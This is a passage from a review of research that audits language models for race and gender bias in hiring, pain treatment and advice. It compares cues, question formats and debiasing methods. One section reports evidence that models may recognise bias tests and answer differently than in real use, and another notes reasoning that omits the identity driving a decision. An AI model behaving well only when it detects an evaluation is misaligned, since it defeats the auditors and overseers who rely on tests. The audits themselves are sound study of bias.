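Early résumé audits disagreed. Veldanda and colleagues (2023) found no difference by race or gender in four chatbots, but did find differences by pregnancy and political affiliation. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* points out that another team found extensive racial and gender bias in the same version of ChatGPT. Salinas and colleagues suspect that Veldanda's team could not detect small effects because it used a yes-or-no outcome. A 2024 study of models that match résumés to job descriptions, described in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found that the models preferred White-associated names in 85.1% of tests. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found that seven of ten models had a significant bias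 against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare.

### Hiring

For each teaching application that Gaebler and colleagues altered, the models received a job description, a résumé and the transcript of a video interview. The eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, and Mistral's showed the smallest differences by race. The moderate advantage for women and minority applicants persisted in every variation the researchers tried on GPT-3.5: four rewordings of the prompt, résumés alone, a mostly White district in West Virginia in place of the diverse Texas one, and an added instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines.

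Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest in the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* that the cause may be post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Post-training is partly meant to correct bias, and it may have overcorrected. They did not test this explanation.

An, Huang and colleagues used a much larger set of invented résumés in a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* paper, which they summarise in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). An earlier version, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), covered only OpenAI's GPT. For the final paper, they randomly combined names, education, experience and skills in about 361,000 résumés and had five models score them from 0 to 100. All five scored women higher than equally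 qualified men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 gave Black women 0.38 points more, White women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less.

These figures show why auditors should examine combinations of race and sex. Black men scored 0.30 points below White men, but Black women scored 0.16 points above White women. If the researchers had compared applicants by race alone, these differences would have nearly cancelled out, leaving a gap of about 0.07 points.

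Even a difference of three-tenths of a point on a 100-point scale can affect who advances, because an employer who uses the scores needs a cut-off and many applicants will fall close to it. An and colleagues estimate that with a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants would reach, GPT-3.5's scoring would lower a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points and raise a Black woman's by 1.7 points and a White woman's by 1.4.

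Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, matched invented candidates to 6,006 real entry-level job postings and asked 14 models to decide, yes or no, whether each candidate should advance to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed by gender. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A positive number means that the model favoured White names or men.

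| Model and release year | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
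| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

GPT-3.5's racial gap was larger than the 1.6 points that the economists Kline, Rose and Walters had found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by a margin that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and ten of the 12 later models in the gender comparison favoured women. There were enough pairs to detect gaps of less than one point, even with a yes-or-no outcome. However, the intervals do not account for the effects of individual names, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

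Gao and colleagues interpret the results as a reversal between generations of models, consistent with changes in post-training. They add that a bias in favour of Black or female candidates is no fairer than the older one. The evidence about recent models is fairly broad, since they come from eight companies. The older generation consists of GPT-3.5 alone, though, and its bias took a different form in each of three audits:

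| Audit | Task for GPT-3.5 | Effect of race | Effect of sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Minority applicants scored higher | Women scored higher |
| An and colleagues | Score invented résumés from 0 to 100 | Black men scored lower than White men, Black women higher than White women | Women scored higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no for entry-level postings | White names got more callbacks | Men got more callbacks |

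Gaebler's team used a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024, whereas Gao's team date theirs to May 2023, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the tasks differed too, and a model's age can't explain everything, because Salinas and colleagues found disadvantages for Black people and women in GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. A company would learn little about how its own screening tool behaves from the year the underlying model came out.

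The wording of a job advertisement can also lead recent models to disadvantage women and minority candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with differently worded advertisements. "Agentic" wording, which stresses traits such as ambition and independence, lowered the scores of female candidates, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). "Communal" wording, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this penalty. Language that hinted at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with effects between 0.65 and 0.76. The models reacted mainly to explicit labels of race and gender, so the effects may be weaker when only a name signals the group.

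Large effect sizes in these studies need careful interpretation. Many researchers report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared candidates whose names signalled race and gender with nameless ones and reported values from about 0.2 to more than 2, with the pattern depending on the platform, the résumé and the group. Some of the largest values came from models that gave almost the same score every time, so a moderate difference in points was divided by a very small standard deviation.

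Audits of recommendation letters have also found smaller gender differences over time. In 2023, Wan and colleagues found substantial gender differences in the language of letters written by GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Alpaca. For *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026), Mao, Glenn and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5.0 thirty pairs of prompts about applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery. They compared the letters on 32 measures of language and found no broad difference between letters for men and women, only small differences in particular kinds of words. Thirty pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about half a standard deviation, so the audit could easily have missed a smaller one.

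### Medicine

Clinicians undertreat pain in racial and ethnic minority patients compared with White patients. Some evidence suggests a gap by sex too. In one emergency-department study, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores. Young and Matthews tested whether language models reproduce these disparities. In their first study, four models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers assessed patients in six short cases. The second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, counting a model with step-by-step reasoning on and off as two configurations. It added 50 clinician-written cases from an earlier collection called Q-Pain. Each case appeared under eight combinations of race and sex, which the researchers either stated outright or signalled through the patient's name.

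Only six of the second study's 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after the narrower correction for multiple comparisons, and none did after the study-wide one. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race, and they favoured Black patients over White men. Four were pain ratings, which were 0.15 to 0.17 points higher for Black patients on a scale from 0 to 10. The other two came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on, which offered an opioid about 10 percentage points more often to Black men and to Black women than to White men.

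The evidence for equal treatment is much stronger for pain ratings than for decisions to offer opioids. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. For opioid decisions, 229 of 238 were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within 5, and covering all 238 would take a margin of 16.3 points. The first study had only six cases and could not exclude differences of about 20 points. The gap between men and women in the emergency-department study was 11 points, so the audit doesn't rule out a disparity of that size in some models.

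The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. Llama 3.2 recommended the high opioid dose for the White male patient in 93% of its responses, and gemma3 did so in 6%. A copy of gemma3 run through a commercial service recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer, although the two setups also differed in software and prompt format. A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of the same model in a different setup. The task was narrow, because each model read one short case and filled in a few fields.

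Young and Matthews review other researchers' audits of medical models, which have had mixed results. One team found that race and sex made no difference when GPT-4 and Gemini assessed the pain of 40 real patients. But GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate most efforts to correct bias through post-training, treated groups differently on the Q-Pain cases.

The highest flip rates come from emergency triage, where Young and Matthews had earlier tested five proprietary models by swapping the patient's gender. Between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers changed, depending on the model. They cite these rates without a noise floor and note that clinical audits rarely compare flip rates with one. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured floors as high as 23.7% for clinical decisions, so a flip rate of 9.9% might be only noise. A rate of 43.8% would be harder to explain that way unless the triage answers were unusually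 unstable. Neither rate shows which gender the models treated as more urgent.

Differences in accuracy between groups are better evidence of a problem than a flip rate alone, because random instability should not consistently make a model less accurate for one group than for another. FairMedQA contains 4,806 pairs of questions, adapted from 801 medical cases, that differ in the patient's demographics. Across twelve models, accuracy differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. This suggests that the reassuring results on pain don't extend to medicine as a whole.

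Race and sex may not be the most important characteristics to test, and an audit that varies only those two can miss other harms. Jarrett and colleagues checked triage decisions against what happened to the patients. They found harmful changes in priority when a record mentioned psychiatric illness, homelessness or substance use, but none for race, language or insurance status.

### Advice to the user

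A chatbot that gives advice produces text rather than a yes, a no or a score, so researchers have to choose which features of the text to measure. Abeliuk and colleagues had three models answer requests for advice in Spanish on nine subjects. Each request began with a sentence giving the user's name. In 118 user profiles, the names indicated both gender and high or low social status, based on research into how names and surnames are distributed in Chile. Another 20 profiles varied only gender.

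Averaged over all topics, the differences were small and mostly not significant. The clearest were in employment advice. GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names (Cohen's d = 0.48). With users who had low-status names, it used more hedges, such as "perhaps" (d = 0.23), and more boosters, which are words that express certainty or emphasis (d = 0.27). The researchers regard this combination as patronising. A second model, used as a judge, rated the advice to users with high-status names as more helpful (d = 0.26), but its helpfulness ratings correlated only moderately (0.42) with those of human readers.

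The direction of the effect varied by model. Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards users with low-status names (d = 0.37), while the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers did not correct for the number of subjects, models and measures they examined, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance. Their finding that names affect tone in employment advice is better supported than any claim about which users benefit.

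Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, also studied career advice, but had the user state an identity directly. They sent 30 requests to an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and to Llama 3.1 70B. They began each request with a sentence identifying the user as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant, for a total of eight identities. Neither model refused any request. GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women, by 0.33 hedging expressions per 100 words (d = 0.50, p = 0.012). Its answers averaged about 150 words, so the difference was about half an expression per answer. Llama's tone was less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men (d = 0.39, p = 0.047).

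These results are weak evidence of bias. Eight identities make 28 pairs, and the researchers compared each pair on four measures in two models, for 224 tests. If identity had no effect, about 11 of the tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The smallest p-value among the differences they highlight is 0.012, which would not remain significant after correcting for even the 28 comparisons on one measure in one model. They also collected only one answer per request and identity, so they could not measure how much answers vary when the identity stays the same. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and call for replication.

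The kind of help a user asks for may matter as much as the identity signal. Abeliuk and colleagues point to a 2025 study in which Sorokovikova and colleagues gave models stated personas. The personas affected advice about salary negotiation, but the researchers found no such bias on a standard set of exam questions. An auditor who tested only factual questions would have missed an effect that could cost users money.

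### What small averages and null results leave open

The direction of bias in these audits varies with the model and the task, and Tonneau and colleagues found that it can also vary between cues for the same group. Recent models often show small average effects or no detectable ones. In Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered comparison of rating and ranking, for example, none of the 36 planned contrasts was statistically significant after correction.

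An average gap near zero can hide many changed decisions. In the 24,024 pairs tested by Gao and colleagues, replacing a White name with a Black one changed the answer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 2,803, or 11.7%. The candidate with the White name won 1,382 of these and the candidate with the Black name 1,421, so the racial gap was only 0.16 percentage points. The model may have been reacting to individual names. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had selected the names to avoid signals of race and ethnicity. Some of gpt-oss-120b's changed answers may also have been noise, because Gao and colleagues treated the models' answers as deterministic and reported no noise floor.

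A null result rules out only effects larger than the audit could detect, and that limit varies widely between audits. For GPT-5.4-mini, Gao and colleagues' interval excludes a racial gap of more than about half a percentage point on their hiring task. Young and Matthews's opioid results do not rule out differences many times larger in some models. Even a gap of half a percentage point would mean 5,000 fewer interviews for every million applicants from the disadvantaged group.

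## How the choice of cue and question format changes an audit's result

Most résumé audits signal race or sex with a name and ask the model for one kind of response, such as a score or a yes-or-no answer. Auditors who signal the same identity differently, or ask the same question in another format, can get a different result from the same model. This explains some of the disagreement between audits, and it limits what any single audit can show about how a model treats a group.

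### What a name carries besides race and sex

Besides race, income, education and citizenship, a first name suggests an age, because names go in and out of fashion. Some names also sound foreign to American readers. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of María Quispe, which suggests both an ethnicity and a social status. How common a name is may matter too. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and a common name is often a single token while a rare one takes several. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that the number of tokens can affect results. If the White names in an audit are more common than the Black names, part of the gap may come from rarity.

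Adding more signs of identity makes the group clearer to the model, but each added sign could itself change the answer. Keita's team made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing names, titles, pronouns and affiliations to match each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The male versions also included words people use more often to describe men, such as "decisive", and the female versions included words such as "empathetic". Five models estimated a salary for every version in each of two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

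That gap could come from the name line or from the adjectives. To find out, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and also made crossed versions, with a man's name line above the female-coded wording and the reverse. Write s(M, m) for the average salary with a male name line and male-coded wording, s(M, f) for a male name line with female-coded wording, and so on. Then

name-line effect = ½[s(M, m) − s(F, m)] + ½[s(M, f) − s(F, f)]

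wording effect = ½[s(M, m) − s(M, f)] + ½[s(F, m) − s(F, f)]

and the two add up exactly to s(M, m) − s(F, f), the original gap. Keita and colleagues ran this on four models. Male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name line raised it in three of the four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one playing the senior expert. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. An audit with only the original versions would have put the whole gap down to gender, and a reader could not have told how much of it would appear for a woman whose résumé called her decisive.

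### One identity, four signals

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different cues for the same group are interchangeable. They generated many variations of questions from an existing collection, in which users asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether someone was treating them illegally. The right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender. The researchers signalled identity in four ways: a note in the system's memory giving the user's first name, a note there stating the identity outright (such as "User is a Black male"), a rewrite of the question in African American Vernacular English, or an earlier conversation by a member of the group placed before the question. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models,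 Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

For each question, the researchers measured how much each cue shifted the model's average answer from its average without any cue. Across questions, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the cue was the same, while the shifts for the same group under different cues correlated at only about 0.66. So which answers changed depended more on the kind of cue than on the group it indicated.

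The comparison probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Black-associated and White-associated names appear in the same memory note, and having any note may shift some answers, which would raise the correlation between groups. The team also averaged over many names but had only one dialect version of each question, so the dialect shifts are noisier, which lowers their correlation with the other shifts. A correlation of 0.98 also doesn't rule out a racial gap, because it would stay the same if every answer to Black users were worse by an equal amount.

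The team therefore also compared average outcomes in nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. Compared with the direction that most cues agreed on, an audit with a single cue would have reached a different conclusion in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority of cues may be wrong. Many of the gaps were also small, especially with names, and with millions of prompts even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

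The disagreement arises partly because models often miss the intended signal. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list of names | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
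| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

These rates are far below the 90% or more that Gaebler and colleagues found for their altered teaching applications. Those applications carried more signs of identity than a first name, and an option to answer "unknown" probably lowers the rate as well. An auditor cannot assume that a model will associate a name with Black people because human readers do, and a null result may only mean that the model did not make that association.

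A cue can change the answer even when the model doesn't infer the user's race. OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black based on dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in it than in either of the other models. Depending on the task, its outcomes ranged from 8% lower to 8% higher than for the same questions in standard English. The language itself probably explains these gaps, since reading level predicted the answers in every combination of model and task. Rewriting a question in dialect lowers its reading level on a standard formula, while adding an earlier conversation raises it.

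*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with more models and a wider range of tasks. The team collected 10.5 million responses from seven models, using six cues for age, gender, and race or ethnicity. The cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, higher than the 0.66 above, because Weeber's team correlated the answers themselves. Those mostly depend on the question, so any two cues will look alike. Tonneau's team first subtracted each question's ordinary answer, leaving only the change caused by the cue.

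The amount of bias found depended heavily on the cue. Each cue was tested on 24 pairings of a task with age, gender or race. A name in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user writes) revealed a difference between groups in one pairing. A statement in the user's own message, such as "I am" followed by the identity, revealed differences in 20. Real past conversations, which come closest to what deployed systems see, revealed differences in nine, and another cue showed exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. The researchers used five conversations per identity and did not control their topics, so some of these nine results could reflect what the people happened to talk about. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a user who states an identity seems to be asking for an answer that takes it into account. If so, audits that use stated identities will tend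 to overstate the differences that most users meet.

### Dialect and stated race

An earlier study of dialect shows how differently a model can respond to two cues for the same group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a technique from linguistics in which people listen to speakers of two dialects and judge their character. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, with translations into standard English, and put each tweet and translation into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts didn't mention race. Because people who speak differently also tend to talk about different things, they also tested tweets in the two dialects with unrelated meanings, and the results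 were much the same.

When GPT-4 was asked directly about African Americans, its strongest associations included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When only the dialect indicated race, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

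These percentages are weak evidence about current models, because ten of the twelve models that Hofmann and colleagues tested were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are far smaller and older than anything a company would now choose for such decisions. The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is of more lasting interest. GPT-3.5's developers had trained it on human feedback, adjusting it towards answers that people rated highly. Its adjectives for African Americans were much more favourable than GPT-3's, but its adjectives for speakers of the dialect were not detectably better, so an auditor who only stated race outright would have concluded that the training had worked.

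The training material may be part of the cause. Developers filter the text that models learn from, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that these filters disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. It also cites findings that reward models, which stand in for human raters during later training, often give lower scores to text in the dialect. Dialect still stands out in the newer models in Tonneau's study, where it disagreed with the majority of cues in six of the nine combinations of task and model, more often than any other cue, though not always to the disadvantage of Black users.

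### Whether race can change while everything else stays the same

If each cue for race gives a different answer, that raises the question of what "the effect of race" refers to. Legal scholars and philosophers had asked this about audits before anyone ran one on a language model. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, an American court held that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) recounts that the computer scientist Judea Pearl cites this sentence to support a causal definition of discrimination. A name-swap audit seems to apply that definition directly.

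Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the definition is wrong. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up to find out how people treat him as a White man. Her objection is conceptual rather than practical. An experimenter who treats race as something that can be switched has to assume that the rest of the person stays the same. But in her view race is a social category made up of the meanings and practices that surround it, so nothing separate is left to hold fixed. She also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an act and condemns it. Calling an act discriminatory therefore requires an account of what the category is and a moral theory of what is fair given what it is, and a measured difference provides neither.

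Many social scientists fall back on the narrower claim that audits measure the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived*, reject this too, arguing that perceiving someone's race is bound up with perceiving other things relevant to the decision, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. On this view, an employer who reads the name Lakisha perceives her race and forms an impression of her schooling and neighbourhood together, rather than in separate steps.

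This dispute affects how auditors should choose names. They often match Black and White names on perceived income so that class does not distort the comparison. If disadvantage is part of what race means to the people and in the texts a model learned from, matching removes part of what the auditor set out to measure. But if class is a separate matter, an audit with unmatched names will count bias against poor people as bias against Black people. A statistical test cannot settle which view is right, because the two views differ on what should count as race.

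The best defense of audits is that they measure the response to a signal, so nobody has to imagine a person whose race changes. The auditor replaces one string of text with another and, with a language model, controls everything else in the input, which no field experiment on employers can do. Tonneau and colleagues come close to this position when they describe apparent race effects as responses to particular names, dialects and patterns of conversation. Abeliuk and colleagues likewise advise interpreting a name's effect as a response to everything the name conveys, and using other cues to study a single attribute.

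With this reply, the measurement remains valid but supports a narrower conclusion. The cue effect of "Lakisha" measures how a model responds to that name. To make a claim about Black applicants, an auditor also needs to know how many of them send that signal, and has to argue that the response is unfair. Kohler-Hausmann's objection therefore seems right about verdicts of discrimination but much weaker as a reason not to run audits.

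### Rating one applicant or ranking several

Like the cue, the format of the question can change an audit's result. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, suspected that audits contradict one another partly because some use ratings and others use comparisons. He wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns, and varied only the name and the stated cause of the need. Fourteen models rated each appeal on its own from 1 to 5, ranked groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group. The table compares minority with White claimants, with 95% intervals. A negative number means a lower priority for minority claimants.

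| Claimants | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | no detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The models favoured all three minority groups in the ratings, but in the rankings they put Asian claimants behind White ones. The ranking interval for Hispanic claimants just includes zero, and the advantage for Black claimants disappeared without reversing. All of these differences are small. Because Lukk had the models rate appeals one at a time but rank them in groups, the change could come from ranking itself or from seeing several appeals together.

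Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to test whether this reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. They planned 36 comparisons, one for each of four groups in each field and format, and none was significant after correction. For their equivalence tests, they used Lukk's figures as the margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The results for Black applicants, compared with White applicants, were as follows:

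| Task | Estimate (95% interval) | Excludes an effect of the size Lukk found? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | Yes, narrowly |
| Rating, lending | +0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074) | Yes |
| Rating, triage | +0.003 points (−0.015 to 0.021) | Yes |
| Ranking, hiring | +0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060) | Yes |
| Ranking, lending | smallest detectable effect 0.132 positions | No |
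| Ranking, triage | smallest detectable effect 0.232 positions | No |

The hiring rating passes the equivalence test because the test uses the 90% interval, which ends at 0.084. But the intervals for ratings in hiring and lending also lie above zero, so a small advantage for Black applicants, about half the size of Lukk's, fits the data at least as well as no advantage. The ranking result for hiring depends on extra data the researchers decided to collect after seeing their first estimate, though they had fixed the margin by then.

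The ranking test also took its margin of 0.067 positions from Lukk's penalty for Asian claimants, but it tested Black applicants, for whom Lukk found no ranking penalty. The test therefore does not rule out the one clear reversal that Lukk reported. The direct comparison of the two formats in hiring gave a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which is wide enough to include a reversal of the published size. The models could also give applicants equal ranks, and the researchers accept that a reversal might still appear when a prompt forces a strict order. When they reran Lukk's charity appeals on their own five models, both estimates pointed in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

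The order in which the prompt listed applicants affected their rankings about as much as any demographic difference did. Applicants listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher on average (0.03 to 0.18). This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the study was too imprecise to show that position matters more. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first would find a preference for White applicants even if the model ignored names. Rotating the order removes this distortion from an audit, but in real use someone still has to be listed first, and an alphabetical list will often give the same people that advantage.

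### When a prompt looks like a test

Lukk asked models to divide money among people whose appeals were identical except for names suggesting different races. The typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. He then disguised the comparison by giving each person a different story, while balancing the stories across races over the whole set. The typical model split the money equally in only 2% of these cases, and the average gap between White and minority claimants rose from $36 to $121. The average gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

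Part of this increase may be an artefact, although it looks as if the models hide a bias whenever they detect a test. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction. Random variation always raises such an average, and the amounts vary much more when the stories differ. A control with varied stories and names from a single group would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

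Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect an audit and answer in the approved way. They may have learned to respond carefully to prompts that resemble the bias tests in their training data, without inferring the prompts' purpose. Or they may divide the money equally because that is the correct answer when nothing relevant differs. He thought the behaviour was specific to race and gender, because the models seldom split the money equally when otherwise similar appeals gave different causes of need. But a cause of need is relevant to who should get help, so that comparison does not rule out the third explanation.

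Vohra and Ravikiran added the missing comparison, using applications that were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood. They also showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request had been for, once as an open question and once with a list of possible purposes.

| What the model had ranked | All ranked equal | Called a fairness test in the model's own words | Fairness test chosen from the list |
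|---|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Identical applications, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Varied applications, names of different races | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Varied applications, names from one group | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The models gave applicants equal ranks as reliably when they differed in a hobby as when they differed in race. Identical applications deserve equal ranks, and the instructions allowed ties, so these results don't show whether the models have a hidden preference. When given a list that included a fairness test, the models chose that option for 74% of the prompts that contained no contrast between groups (right-hand column). Because such a list can easily mislead, the open question is the better guide.

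An audit is weaker evidence about real use when a model recognises it as a test, because the model may behave differently in the two settings. Suppose a model treats groups alike whenever a prompt resembles a bias test and favours one of them otherwise. An audit built from such prompts will find no gap, however large the gap is for real applicants, and more requests will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. We don't know whether any of these models behaves that way. The researchers asked the models about the test's purpose after they had answered, and a model that can identify the purpose when asked may not have used that information in its earlier answer. Their design also always paired identical applications with a recognisable test. Separating the two would require prompts that are recognisable as tests but contain applications of different quality.

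The 89% figure applies to several identical applications shown side by side. When the models saw a single application, as in most résumé audits, they never called it a fairness test in their own words. That makes the problem less pressing for an audit such as Gao and colleagues', though a prompt that nobody would recognise as a test can still differ from those employers write.

### Adding the details of a real job

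Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined how much that difference matters. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and gender gaps. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with short prompts, using four such instructions and real résumés from the information technology field. They then kept the instructions and added a company's name, location and the description of its culture from its public careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

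The gaps came back, reaching 12 percentage points in the rate of interview offers. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11. With material about the technology company Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. When the researchers deleted phrases from Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained this direction, the gaps stayed about the same size.

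The effect of changing the format depended on the added context in ways that would have been hard to predict. Asking the models to reason before they answered removed the racial gap in the Meta version, but telling them to accept only the top 10% brought it back. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent identity, its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

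The models also responded to a cue other than a name. On anonymised résumés, Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black university, Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly White one, Georgetown or Emory. Several models favoured the candidates from the Black universities. A college signals prestige and region as well as race, so the researchers looked inside the models. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, or vectors. From a separate set of invented scenarios, they found the direction u in which these vectors differ most consistently between Black and White people, and the midpoint b between the two groups along it. They then changed every vector v to

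v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

which moves it to the midpoint along u and leaves the rest alone. After they did this for race and gender, the gaps generally fell below 2.5 points, including the one between colleges. The scenarios did not involve colleges, so this is fairly good evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to prestige. It is also some help to the defenders of audits in the dispute over perceived race, since the different signals seem to act partly through a shared internal feature, at least in these models.

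The study does not show how large the gaps are in actual hiring. It used about 110 résumés from one field, and most prompts had no detailed job description. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, so the gaps may partly reflect the model overreacting to that instruction in a more detailed setting. Limiting interviews to the top 10% also raises the threshold for getting one, which can change the gap by itself.

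Later audits have tested parts of Karvonen and Marks's result. Gao and colleagues tested newer models with real job postings, and the significant racial gaps they found also favoured Black names but never exceeded about 3 points. This supports the direction of Karvonen and Marks's gap but casts some doubt on its size. Keita's team built a longer hiring process and told the model in one role that it had formal training in fairness. This widened the gender gap in some models and narrowed it in others, which agrees with the finding that instructions are an unreliable remedy. But the gap in this study favoured men and was in salaries, and the request named no employer. When the same models listed suitable jobs for the same résumés, they suggested management only slightly more often for men, so the choice of which answer to score also affected how biased the models appeared. A direct test of Karvonen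 and Marks's result would send current models the same résumés with and without the company material, and score the same decision each time.

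## How group differences are estimated from usage logs

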